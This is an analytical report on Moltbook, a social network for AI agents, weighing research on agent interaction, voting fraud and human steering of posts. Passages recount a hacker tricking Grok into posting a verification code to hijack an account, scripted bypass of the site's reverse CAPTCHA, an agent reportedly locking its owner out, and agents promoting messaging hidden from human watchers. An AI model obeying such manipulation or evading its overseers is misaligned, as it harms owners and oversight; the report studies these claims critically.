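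*Welcome to Moltbook* describes a widely shared case in which people traced a post about an agent-only language to the owner of the agent that wrote it. The owner had not told the agent to raise the subject, and the agent insisted that it had only wanted a more efficient language. The essay is openly sceptical of this answer. It's hard to know how far to trust it, since a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened. Eudaemon_0, the most prominent advocate of encrypted messaging between agents, was promoting an app that its owner had made.

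Proposing a language is also much easier than using one. Agents would have to learn it, remember it between sessions and keep it secret from everyone else. A public forum is a bad place to start, because if another agent can work out a message from the post, a person can paste it into a chatbot and ask for a translation. Five hundred posts would be about 0.2% of the total from Moltbook's first twelve days alone.

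Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, likens the alarm over Moltbook to the 2017 panic over Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a secret language. Facebook had trained the bots to bargain with each other, and they drifted into a garbled shorthand because their training didn't reward proper English.

### Reddit, science fiction and the agents' own circumstances

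The simplest explanation for this material is that the models were trained on similar text. Reddit is one of the main sources of training text for language models, so a model on a site laid out like Reddit should be very good at writing like Redditors. Alexander made this point in his first survey and mentioned r/SubredditSimulator, a Reddit community where much simpler bots had been imitating users for years. Willison told the New York Times that the agents were playing out science fiction scenarios from their training data. Rebellious machines, robot religions and secret codes are all common in science fiction.

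The borrowing is easy to see in some posts. The post praising Olaf Scholz as a leader with a long-term plan for Germany appeared in January 2026, eight months after he left office, which suggests the model was working from old text. Another agent wrote that "rereading" the science fiction novel *Accelerando* was different as an AI, and Alexander wondered what the agent had been the last time it read the book.

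Agents also changed their style to suit the site they were on. Within days, there were copies of Moltbook that parodied other websites. One was AgentChan, named after 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Agents there used 4chan's formatting correctly but weren't especially offensive. A site's layout seems to have affected the form of the posts more than their content, as one would expect if alignment training also influenced the agents.

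Alexander replies to the training-data explanation that Moltbook's agents were "playing themselves". Unlike a fictional robot, an OpenClaw agent really does forget, and its owner can replace its model overnight. The agent that wrote the bug report had a key that failed on a specific request. The assistant that reminded an Indonesian family to pray brought Islamic law into so many discussions that another agent borrowed its terms for sincerity and showing off. Details like these came from the agents' own files and recent work.

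These two accounts are compatible. Training supplied the genres, such as the confession, the manifesto and the list of tips, and an agent's own situation could supply the details. It is hard to tell how often the details came from an agent's situation, since agents also invented conversations with their owners.

The Reddit explanation fits the religions least well. Spiralist writing also appears in private chats that look nothing like Reddit, so Emergence probably comes more from a tendency of the models themselves. That tendency must come from training too, but it can appear without a forum.

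### How the strangest posts came to look typical

On 30 January, the most upvoted post on Moltbook described a routine coding task that an agent had done well. The Chinese post about forgetting came second. A day or so later, both had dropped out of the top ten. Jiang and colleagues list "A Message from Shellraiser" in first place by then, with 316,857 upvotes, followed by posts such as "The Coronation of KingMolt" and several advertisements for coins.

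Those votes can't represent what agents liked. The top ten had 1.33 million upvotes in total, about a hundred for every agent that had so far posted or created a submolt. Alexander concluded that Shellraiser's owner had found a way to generate unlimited votes. No score in the forty-day data of *Form Without Function* comes close to Shellraiser's, so either Moltbook later removed the false votes or that data set lacks the posts. The list is better evidence that a few owners wanted to sell coins than it is for Jiang and colleagues' interpretation that "power-and-wealth narratives" dominated the attention of agents.

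Even if no one had cheated, a visitor who sorted posts by popularity would have seen almost nothing outside the top tenth. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites an analysis in which that tenth received 96.64% of all upvotes.

People then filtered the posts again by choosing which ones to share. A manifesto against humanity could reach millions on X, while people were less likely to share a screenshot of a bug report. Alexander's first survey, which introduced many readers to the site, was also a selection, described in its title as a "best of". *Welcome to Moltbook* judges that most of the site was real, but that the more widely a post spread, the more likely it was to be fake in some way. Its main complaint about the rest is that it was boring. It cites an estimate that a third of messages were duplicates and finds most of the others generic.

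*52.5% of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* checked a random sample of 1,000 posts from 31 January for 48 traits relevant to AI safety. "Desire for self-improvement" is a broad label, and many agents were asking for better ways to manage their memory files. The figure therefore probably includes a lot of ordinary requests for advice, which would make the finding less alarming than the title sounds.

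About three in ten of the posts that Jiang and colleagues labelled were greetings, and two in ten were opinions. Technical posts, reflections on being an AI, project announcements and advertisements for tokens each made up roughly a tenth. The rest varied widely, and only about one post in seventy was about politics.

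## Whether the agents conversed and formed communities

Agents on Moltbook commented on many posts but seldom conversed. They rarely replied to one another's comments, and the agents that wrote the posts usually didn't return to the discussion. Estimates of how rare exchanges were depend heavily on which comments researchers collected and what they counted as a reply.

### Turning comments into a network

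To study who talks to whom, researchers draw a network with a point for each agent. A link runs from one agent to another if the first has commented on something the second wrote, and ten such comments still make only one link. Suppose that four agents called Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dov do the following:

| Event | Link if replies to comments count | Link if only post authors count |
|---|---|---|
| Ben comments on Ada's post | Ben → Ada | Ben → Ada |
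| Cleo comments on Ada's post | Cleo → Ada | Cleo → Ada |
| Dov comments on Ada's post | Dov → Ada | Dov → Ada |
| Ada replies to Ben's comment | Ada → Ben | None |
| Cleo comments on Ben's post | Cleo → Ben | Cleo → Ben |

Reciprocity is the share of links that have a matching link in the other direction. In the middle column, two of the five links match (Ben to Ada and Ada to Ben), so reciprocity is 40%. In the right-hand column it is zero, because that method treats every comment in a thread as addressed to the author of the post. Ada's reply to Ben would count as a link to herself, which isn't allowed, so the method leaves out the only exchange in the example.

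Reply depth is how far down a thread a comment sits. If a direct comment on a post has depth 1, Ada's reply to Ben has depth 2, and the five comments have an average depth of 1.2.

Clustering measures how often an agent's contacts are linked to each other, ignoring the direction of links. Ada's three contacts form three pairs, and only Ben and Cleo are linked, so Ada scores 1/3. Ben and Cleo each have two contacts, who are linked, so both score 1. Local clustering is the average of these scores, which is 0.78 without Dov, who has only one contact. Global clustering pools everyone's pairs instead, and three of the five are linked, which gives 0.6.

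The two measures can differ widely when one agent is very popular. If 97 more agents each left a single comment on Ada's post, local clustering would fall only to 0.67, but global clustering would fall to 0.0006, because almost none of Ada's 100 contacts would be connected to each other.

### Many comments, few replies

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, up to the morning of 31 January. Its sample has 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 agents. Nearly all the posts (94.6%) received a comment, but 93.5% of the comments received no reply. Discussions had an average depth of 1.07 and a maximum depth of 5. Li, using data up to 10 February, found that 93.8% of comments were at the shallowest level.

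The pattern lasted through the forty days covered by *Form Without Function*. In 85.6% of the 519,297 threads with comments, every comment replied directly to the post, and in 91.4% the post's author never commented. On Reddit, according to research the paper cites, authors take part in 30–40% of their own threads.

The share of flat threads is probably a little too high. Half the threads had at most two commenters besides the author, so little discussion was possible. Moltbook's API also didn't return all nested replies, and the crawler went back to collect every level of replies for only 7,243 busy posts. But threads in Holtz's sample had more comments, about eight per post, and were just as shallow.

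The median time to a first comment was 24 seconds in Holtz's sample and 55 seconds in the forty-day data. *Form Without Function* treats this speed as a sign of automatic responders that waited for new posts and replied without properly reading them. However, ordinary agents could also have been this fast. If 6,000 agents each visited once every four hours at random times, one would arrive about every 2.4 seconds, and a language model can read a short post and answer it within seconds.

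*Form Without Function* also argues that most comments were unrelated to the post above them. A classifier trained on debates found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2% and conflict in 0.01%. But a joke or a welcome can respond to a post without arguing for or against it. The paper's topic analysis suggests that comments were more relevant than this. It sorted posts and comments into nine topics, and the average author's comments matched the post's topic 53.1% of the time, compared with about 18% expected from random matching, given how common each topic was.

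Some accounts clearly weren't responding to anything. Holtz found that 34.1% of posts and comments were exact duplicates. One message, which began "we are drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times. Another 1,557 duplicates began "this hits different", a phrase that would fit under almost any post. Li attributes a figure of about a third to Lin and colleagues, possibly by mistake, since Li's description closely matches Holtz's results.

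Holtz writes that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages, but the counts listed for them add up to only 7.5%. Near-copies were rare among the remaining messages. Accounts that repeated a message were therefore mostly pasting fixed text, because a language model that wrote the same comment a thousand times would normally vary the wording.

### How often agents returned a comment

In Li's network of 22,620 agents and 68,207 links, only 371 pairs of agents had links in both directions. Those pairs account for 742 links, or 1.09% of the total, a reciprocity rate that Li calls 23 times lower than in human social networks.

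The true reciprocity was probably higher than the measured 1.09%. Li had only 447,043 of the 3.86 million comments from the period, or 11.6%, and 39% of those had no author name, so they couldn't form links. A pair counts as mutual only if the sample includes a comment in each direction. If each link had an independent 11.6% chance of being in the sample, the measured reciprocity would be 11.6% of the true value, which would then be 9.4%.

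This illustrates how large the error could be and is not an estimate. Li collected every thread at first and later favoured busy ones, and agents that often commented on each other were more likely to appear. Li also counted only links to post authors, so the network leaves out authors' replies to commenters, such as Ada's.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also measured reciprocity, over different periods. *MoltNet* merged ten public data sets.

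| Study | Period | Comments in sample | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January – 8 February | 192,410 | About 1% |
| Li | 27 January – 10 February | 447,043 | 1.09% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January – 28 February | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January – 9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Price and colleagues agree with Li, but their sample has similar gaps. It contains 20,040 posts, less than a tenth of the number Brach and colleagues collected for almost the same dates, and at most 100 direct comments per post. Only 4,032 of its 15,083 accounts both posted and commented, which an account had to do to belong to a mutual pair. Nearly half the accounts (46.3%) acted only once in the sample.

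Holtz's much higher figure comes from a fairly complete collection, with up to 1,000 comments per post, and it includes replies to comments. The sample has roughly 8,000 such replies and 6,899 mutual pairs, so agents replying to comments on their own posts could account for much of the difference. The site was also much smaller then, with about 6,000 active agents, so an agent was more likely to encounter another agent twice than it was a week later.

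The comparison with people is also weak. One human figure these papers use, 22% on Twitter, is the share of users who follow each other. Following someone back takes one click and lasts until the user cancels it, but returning a comment requires finding a post by that agent and having something to say about it. A Reddit comment network built in the same way would be a better baseline.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares a network of 17,417 agents, collected on 2 February, with versions whose links were shuffled at random while each agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Groups of three agents that included two agents linked in both directions were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones. Low reciprocity therefore wasn't just a result of a few accounts writing most of the comments.

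The larger samples suggest that at least 3% of links were reciprocated over the first month or so, and probably a much higher share in the first few days. That is still not much conversation, but it is well above 1%.

### Clusters and communities

Studies also disagree about whether Moltbook's agents formed close groups. Hou and Ji report more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they examined. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports low clustering, at 0.109. Holtz found high local clustering (0.470) and low global clustering (0.043) in the same network.

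The disagreement is partly about definitions. A few very popular agents can keep global clustering low while local clustering stays high, as with Ada's 97 extra commenters. Hou and Ji call their measure the average clustering coefficient, which normally means the local one, but they give the formula for the global one, so it is unclear which of Holtz's figures theirs should match.

Sample size also affects measured clustering. Ting and colleagues wanted 10,000 posts, but limits on Moltbook's API left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. They don't state how many agents their network contains, but they report an average of 4.164 links per agent and a density, the share of possible links that exist, of 0.011. Dividing the average by the density gives the number of other agents each agent could link to, which implies a network of about 380 agents. A sample this small leaves out most of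 an agent's contacts, and with them most of the triangles that clustering measures.

Local clustering can be high even when groups of agents don't know each other well. If two accounts comment on almost everything, including each other's posts, they form a triangle with almost every agent that posts. Moltbook had accounts like this. In Holtz's network, the average agent had commented on 11.7 others but the median agent on only one, so a small number of accounts did most of the commenting.

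Researchers also used other methods to look for larger groups with more internal links than expected by chance. Hou and Ji found that Moltbook split into such groups more clearly than shuffled versions of the network did. But in Price and colleagues' comment network, 69.6% of links ran between groups. They also built a second network linking agents that had posted in the same submolt, even if they had never exchanged a comment. One of its tightest groups consisted of 14 accounts that all promoted a cryptocurrency called Nano and look more like an advertising campaign than a community.

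Few submolts kept to a subject, though they were the natural place for communities to form. *Form Without Function* examined 863 submolts with at least ten posts and found that 92.5% contained a broad mixture of the paper's 13 topics, while only 12 submolts were clearly focused. The chess submolt "covers everything except chess". The site's instructions probably contributed, since every example of publishing a post used the submolt "general", and no example showed an agent choosing a community by its interests.

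Feng and colleagues found more signs of shared customs. Using a language model, they identified at least one group of posts with a consistent format in 130 of 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. When token-minting posts flooded the site, some agents objected, and one complained of "zero actual conversations". Of 886 distinct posts discussing the flood in submolts meant for other subjects, 305 were complaints.

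Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents enforcing their communities' norms, even in submolts that the flood had not reached. That seems too generous, because an agent could see minting posts in the main feed and dislike them without belonging to any community. Some recognised formats were also just the commands for minting tokens, which agents had to copy exactly.

Across the whole site, activity looked more like that of human communities. De Marzo and colleagues, who had the largest data set, found many of the same statistical regularities, along with some distinctive patterns. Holtz found two patterns also seen in human communities: a few agents produced most of the activity, and a chain of about three links was enough to connect most pairs. But non-social networks can have short chains too, so the chains don't show that the agents had relationships.

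### Who got the attention

Researchers measure inequality of attention with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every post or account has the same number of upvotes and approaches 1 if one has them all. According to Li, Tunguz found a Gini of 0.979 for upvotes in a crawl of nearly 100,000 posts. Price and colleagues found 0.992 across accounts, compared with 0.601 for posts per account.

False votes like Shellraiser's probably inflated these figures. One post in Price and colleagues' sample had 886,840 upvotes. When they removed 16 accounts with implausible scores, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.837, which is still very unequal.

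Comments appear less concentrated than upvotes. In Hou and Ji's network, the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming links, while in the other sample the top fifth of accounts received 98.8% of upvotes. Comments are probably a better guide to which agents others noticed, although spam could inflate them too.

Agents that received many comments rarely wrote many themselves. Price and colleagues ranked agents both as recipients and as commenters, and no agent was in the top 20 on both lists. Senator_Tommy, for instance, received comments from 288 agents but commented on posts by only 12. Eudaemon_0, the advocate of encrypted messaging, was an exception. It received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401.

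Comments rarely received votes, so agents had little sign of whether others liked their replies. In the forty-day data, 97.3% of the 6.7 million comments had no upvotes, and all the comments together received only 1,084 downvotes.

### Did contact change what agents wrote?

People who spend time in a community tend to pick up its habits. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether this happened to Moltbook's agents. The team, which is separate from that of the other Li cited in this report, used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from before 9 February, after removing posts that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Like Brach and colleagues, they used embeddings, which let them measure how similar two posts were.

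Their test of upvotes divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten. Within a group, they found the average position of the three highest-scoring posts (top), the three lowest (bottom) and all ten (now). They then checked where the agent's next ten posts (next) stood on average:

Net progress = [distance(next, bottom) − distance(now, bottom)] − [distance(next, top) − distance(now, top)]

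A positive result means the agent moved away from its unpopular posts and towards its popular ones. To see what would happen by chance, the team shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and were almost identical to the shuffled ones, so upvotes had no visible effect on what agents wrote next.

In a second test, the team checked whether agents picked up ideas from the posts they commented on. For each comment, the team compared the agent's 20 posts before it and 20 posts after it with the post it had commented on. The later posts were no more similar to that post than the earlier ones were, and the results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

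The team also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. This is weaker evidence that agents had no shared idea of which accounts were influential, because posts from little-known accounts were often ignored anyway.

The two main tests are well designed, but they could have missed some effects. The first required at least 20 posts per agent and the second at least 40, all within the first twelve days, so the results cover only unusually prolific accounts, some of which were probably running scripts. Many posts had no upvotes. If most of an agent's ten posts had the same score, the division into popular and unpopular posts was partly arbitrary, and there was little difference for the test to detect.

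Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about upvotes. They studied 9,214 agents whose public profiles had descriptions of at least 50 characters, and compared each description with the agent's posts before and after its most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71.0% of the agents posted content less similar to their descriptions afterward. They attribute this change to the upvotes.

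But time alone could have produced the change. In another test by Feng and colleagues, which did not consider upvotes, similarity between agents' descriptions and everything they had written fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Token-minting posts also made up 57.2% of the researchers' data, and most of those appeared on 9 February. An agent that had a popular post in the first week and then minted tokens would seem to have drifted because of its success. The researchers had no shuffled comparison that could rule this out.

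They also found that agents with high karma, Moltbook's reputation score, published about 60% of their posts after their most popular one, compared with about 35% for agents with less karma. Again, this could happen even if agents don't care about votes. If an agent has only two posts and either is equally likely to be the more popular, on average 25% of its posts will come after the more popular one. For an agent with many posts, the figure is close to 50%. Posts from the first days also had more time to collect votes, which would raise the figure for agents that joined early and kept posting.

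Both papers could be right, since an agent could move away from its profile without moving towards its popular posts. But Li and colleagues are more convincing on whether upvotes caused a change, because of the shuffled comparison. A researcher could test this directly by upvoting a random selection of posts and comparing what their authors wrote next with what other agents wrote.

Agents did seem to react to the posts they were commenting on. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were also hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. Hostile accounts may have gathered in the same threads, but we would also expect this pattern from language models, because they continue the text they receive. It is much easier for an agent to respond to a post within a thread than to use something from it in posts a week later.

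### Memory, the feed and the models

*Form Without Function* concludes that Moltbook reproduced the form of social media without its function. This is a mostly fair description of the typical thread. Agents had profiles, votes and communities, but few exchanges went beyond one comment. The paper goes too far in treating the function as wholly absent, given the mutual pairs in Holtz's sample and the number of comments that matched their post's topic.

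The description also doesn't explain why agents conversed so little. One explanation is that they had few opportunities, since the checklist didn't send them back to their own posts until March and they usually had no full record of what they had read.

The feed also made repeat meetings unlikely. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8% came from one agent mentioning another. Agents apparently commented on whatever posts were new, regardless of who had written them. Many also stopped visiting within days, so an agent that returned to continue an exchange might have found that the other agent had left.

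The same explanation fits the tests of socialization. Upvotes can't influence an agent that never looks at its scores, and a post can't influence an agent's later writing if the software has dropped that post from the model's input. In Smallville, where agents had a memory system and daily routines built for social life, they formed relationships and organised events together. This suggests that language models can sustain more interaction than they did on Moltbook, at least when someone designs the setting for it.

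The main evidence against this view is that agents were no more likely to take part in threads they had started after the March rewrite put replies first. *Form Without Function* therefore attributes their absence to the models, but its four days of data after the change are too few to settle the matter.

Memory and the feed probably explain most of the missing conversation, since they limited what agents could do regardless of the models' own tendencies. The models may still have contributed, because an agent that tends to answer every post with polite agreement gives the post's author little reason to reply, even if the author comes back and reads the answer.

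## How people steered what agents posted

Language models probably wrote most of the text on Moltbook, but people influenced it in ways that ranged from choosing an agent's personality to typing a post themselves. A post rarely shows how a person influenced it, because every post reaches the site as the same kind of API request. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), a report for The Verge, quotes the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, who suspected that people were behind some of the most viral posts but called this "close to impossible to measure".

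### Degrees of steering

| What the owner does | What the model still chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a persona | The timing, topic and wording | An agent that always talks like a pirate |
| Suggests a topic or an aim | The wording and often the timing | "Go viral" |
| Orders a particular post | The wording | "Announce my new app on Moltbook" |
| Supplies the text | Nothing, unless it edits the text | An agent publishes its owner's paragraph |
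| Posts by hand through the API | Nothing | A reporter poses as an agent |

A post is human-directed if the agent's owner chose the text, topic or timing of that particular post. A persona or a standing aim such as "go viral" doesn't make a post human-directed by itself, because it applies to everything the agent writes. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune that some posts were by people, some were by AI, and "some kind of middle thing" was by AI on a topic that a person had guided.

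Some personas tightly constrained what the model wrote. Alexander came across Captain Clawd, who talked like a pirate, and OpenRabbi, who talked like a rabbi, and found both extremely boring. Other agents used a default persona file that their owners may never have read. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces this file, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that receives this line on every turn needs little encouragement to write about its identity.

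*When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs' study of harmful posts on Moltbook, argues that people determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up because they write its settings files. This overstates owners' influence, since OpenClaw's developers wrote the default persona, Moltbook added an item to the heartbeat checklist, and agents write much of their own memory files.

In an MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agent software for businesses, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", from setup to publishing. That is true of setup, since an owner has to install the agent and send it to the site. But the heartbeat then activates the agent every half hour, and it can post without a new request. Greyling's claim is true of publishing only if the owner's earlier instructions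 count as explicit direction for every later post.

### What owners said they had asked for

Alexander searched X for people who had disclosed their prompts. He reported in Astral Codex Ten that four people or agents were willing to talk about them, and that most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". Such prompts would explain a lot of strange posts even if nobody had asked for a religion or a manifesto. Four is a very small sample, though, and an owner who had dictated a famous post would have had good reason not to say so.

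Owners also had a reason to exaggerate their agents' independence, because a story about an agent acting alone attracted more attention. An account called samaltman spammed other agents with messages meant to make them shut down. Its owner, Waldemar, said he had only told it to "save the environment". He said the agent then locked him out of his accounts, and a friend had to unplug the computer it was running on. Alexander didn't believe the story and called it performance art, partly because no other OpenClaw agent had shown anything like that level of ability.

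In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) asked owners more systematically. They started with 30,076 agents that posted regularly and measured how varied each one's output was, by the average difference in meaning between texts it wrote in the same week. They also measured how distinctive that output was, by the difference in meaning between each text and the five most similar ones by other agents. In July and August they interviewed 11 owners, some with unusually novel agents and some with typical ones, and surveyed 53 owners of distinctive agents.

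All 11 owners had given their agents guidance or source material. The owners of more varied agents cared more about novelty, supplied a wider range of material and changed it when the output became repetitive. Other owners also noticed repetition but minded it less. How often an owner intervened did not by itself distinguish the two groups. This suggests that owners can strongly influence what their agents post without ordering individual posts, for instance by giving an agent an unusual set of books to read.

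These interviews are better evidence about committed hobbyists than about the people behind the first weekend's viral posts. The team recruited only owners whose agents had at least four weeks of usable data, and most early agents had stopped posting within forty days. All 11 interviewees were men, and eight worked in technology. The link between owners' habits and novelty is only a correlation, so a more interesting agent may have encouraged its owner to put in more effort.

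### Posting without an agent

In the strongest form of steering, people posted directly, without an agent. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, joined Moltbook by running the commands that the site gave to agents. ChatGPT helped him, and it was fairly easy, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* showed that a person could also post with a basic POST request, the kind of message a web browser sends when someone submits a form. In its first weeks, the site could not check whether the sender was a language model, a script or a person.

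In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle called a reverse CAPTCHA to keep people out. An ordinary CAPTCHA sets a task that people find easy and programs find hard, such as picking out the traffic lights in a photograph. Moltbook responds to a new post with a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in garbled text, and the sender has to return the answer within a short time. An invented example is "A lOb-ster sw.ims at tWen ty meters and sl ows by fi-ve". A language model can find the answer, 15, within seconds, but a person might run out of time while deciphering the words.

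But a person can use a short script to send their own text to Moltbook, pass the puzzle to a chatbot's API and return the chatbot's answer. 10a Labs reports that people could also get past the test manually. Passing it therefore shows at most that the sender had access to a language model, which doesn't reveal who wrote the post. The test also doesn't stop an owner from giving an agent finished text to post, since the agent solves the puzzle as usual.

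### Fake screenshots and products for sale

People could also influence how the public saw Moltbook by faking screenshots, without posting there. In Platformer, Newton lists several popular posts on X that turned out to be fake. In one, an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Another showed a CAPTCHA supposedly built by agents to exclude people, which required clicking "verify" 10,000 times in under a second. Moltbook announced its real reverse CAPTCHA about two weeks later.

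Stewart wrote on X that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". He looked into who was behind some of the most widely shared posts, using the links from claimed agents' profiles to their owners' X accounts. He told Field that two high-profile posts about how AIs might communicate secretly came from agents whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps.

A "fake" post could be one that had never existed, or a real one that an agent's owner had probably arranged. The difference matters for Moltbook's most influential endorsement. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, praised the agents' behaviour as "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", and Newton writes that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting were fake. But Eudaemon_0 publicly told Karpathy that it had written the post about encryption. If this was the post in the screenshot, it was real but connected to a product.

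### Eudaemon_0 and its owner's app

Eudaemon_0, one of the few agents that others treated as an authority, campaigned for messaging that was secure against "humans watching the feed". The app it recommended, Claude Connect, was its owner's product. Many people took the campaign as a sign that agents wanted to conspire. In its reply to Karpathy, the agent said that its owner could read everything it wrote and that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties. It also credited its rapid rise up the leaderboard to constant work with its owner.

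It is unclear how strongly the owner steered these posts. He may have ordered them, but an agent that helps build a messaging app would often have that work in its input when it visited Moltbook, so it could easily have raised the subject unprompted. Alexander thought the story was more about "excessive AI loyalty" than rebellion, perhaps with some direct control by the owner. He took a similar view of another agent, Otto, which advertised a project connected to its owner. Otto's X account claimed that it did so "autonomously". Alexander thought it was, at best, an agent promoting the project it had been working on.

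The owner's app, Claude Connect, may itself have affected what Eudaemon_0 wrote. Eudaemon_0 constantly brought up the terms for sincerity and showing off that it had borrowed from the prayer assistant. Alexander knew of no other agent that had absorbed another's ideas so thoroughly. He guessed that Claude Connect kept messages from other agents permanently in Eudaemon_0's input. If so, the app was steering the posts even when the owner gave no instructions.

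### The false Grok

An account using the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted a message about its love for Elon Musk. Alexander considered it an obvious fake because Grok lacked the software an agent needs to post on Moltbook. But the account had passed the site's ownership check, which meant the real Grok account on X had published the required code.

O'Reilly explained to Field how he had done this. He registered a Moltbook account called Grok-1 and received a code to post on X. He then talked to the real Grok there and tricked it into posting the code. Moltbook accepted the post as proof of ownership, which gave O'Reilly control of the verified account. Alexander had guessed at a similar method, which needed only a public request for Grok to repeat a sentence.

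Moltbook's ownership check was much weaker for accounts run by a chatbot than for accounts whose owners controlled what they posted, and it could never confirm which model, if any, was writing.

### Shellraiser and the tokens

Cryptocurrency gave people another reason to steer agents. A memecoin is a token with no product or income behind it, so its price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. Anyone holding a coin named after an agent could profit if that agent became famous.

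The post in which Shellraiser declared itself king had 316,416 upvotes when Alexander looked, far more than any earlier post. The votes put it at the top of the site, where visitors looking for the agents' favourite topics would see it first. A Shellraiser memecoin was already on sale. Alexander was sure that a person had orchestrated the campaign, which in his view "tells us nothing about AI behavior".

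He did not know where the votes came from. Wiz found weaknesses that could explain them. One person could register any number of accounts, and outsiders could change some of the database's records until it was repaired. The database listed KingMolt, the rival king, with 502,223 karma but only 18 followers, and an account with that much real support would surely have had more.

Other coins depended on human attention in the same way. The MOLT token rose faster after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. An agent called DonaldTrump left spam on hundreds of posts, apparently to advertise a memecoin. People also created coins in honour of popular agents, so a coin named after an agent did not necessarily come from that agent or its owner.

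### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

The largest flood of comments that researchers have traced to a few accounts is in Li's collection. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments Li had collected up to 5 February: EnronEnjoyer (46,074), WinWard (40,219), MilkMan (30,970) and SlimeZone (14,136). Of their comments with usable timestamps, 99.8% were from 5 February, so EnronEnjoyer must have averaged about one comment every two seconds that day.

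The four accounts probably wrote a much smaller share of all comments. Their output would be about 6% of the 2.2 million comments that Brach and colleagues collected up to 7 February, which is still a very large amount for four accounts.

Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. They commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, on average, compared with 2.4 hours for others. All four almost stopped commenting after 5 February.

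The short gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because four unrelated scripts checking the same list of new posts would also comment within seconds of each other, mostly before the posts had many upvotes. It's harder to explain why four unrelated people would start and stop on the same day, although a new restriction on the site could have stopped them all at once.

Li's main evidence against a single operator is that the four accounts' comments were unusually varied. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, two comments by the same account had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for other prolific commenters. But comments by different accounts among the four were about as similar, averaging 0.160. This could be because a single program wrote for all four accounts and varied its text, or because separate programs used similar models to answer the same posts. A single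 operator seems likely but isn't proven.

10a Labs identified two coordinated spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Total posts or comments are therefore a poor measure of how many agents took part, let alone how many people.

### How many agents and people took part

| Date or period (2026) | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Owners in the database | About 17,000 |
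| 2 February | Registered agents | 1.5 million |
| 27 January – 10 February | Accounts that posted or commented, in Li's data | 55,932 |
| 28 January – 13 February | Accounts that posted, in 10a Labs' data | About 39,500 |
| 6 June | Registered agents | 2,895,874 |
| 6 June | Agents with a verified owner | 206,839 |
| 27 January – 15 June | Accounts that posted or commented, in Lai and colleagues' data | 181,585 |

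Wiz divided the 1.5 million registered agents by the 17,000 owners to get 88 agents per person, and concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". This average can be very misleading if a few people registered huge numbers of agents. According to The Daily Wire, Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had registered about 500,000. Without those agents, the average falls to about 59.

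Probably almost no owner had even 59 agents. Hardly any of the X accounts in *Form Without Function* had claimed more than one agent, so the 17,000 owners had probably claimed only slightly more than 17,000 agents in total. Nearly all the other registrations would then have had no owner on record. The 88-to-1 ratio is therefore better evidence that the membership figure was inflated than of who wrote the posts.

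Counts of accounts that wrote something are more useful. In *Dissecting the Internet's Most Novel Creature*, Tunguz found more than 37,000 agents posting and commenting in a crawl of the first weekend. Li's two-week count is about 4% of the 1.5 million registrations. It is also more than three times the number of owners Wiz found, partly because people kept joining after 31 January. 10a Labs covered a slightly longer period than Li but reached a lower total because it left out accounts that only commented.

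By June, only 7.1% of registered agents had a verified owner. The number of verified agents was fairly close to the 181,585 accounts that Lai and colleagues found had written something by mid-June. These figures suggest that tens of thousands of agents took part in the first two weeks and somewhat under 200,000 by the summer. The number of people behind these agents is less certain. It could not have been much higher than the number of participating accounts, but it could have been much lower.

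### Evidence that machines wrote much of the text

This interference led some readers to conclude that people had written nearly everything. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that this was impossible because too many comments arrived too quickly. Newton also took the volume as a sign that machines had written much of the site.

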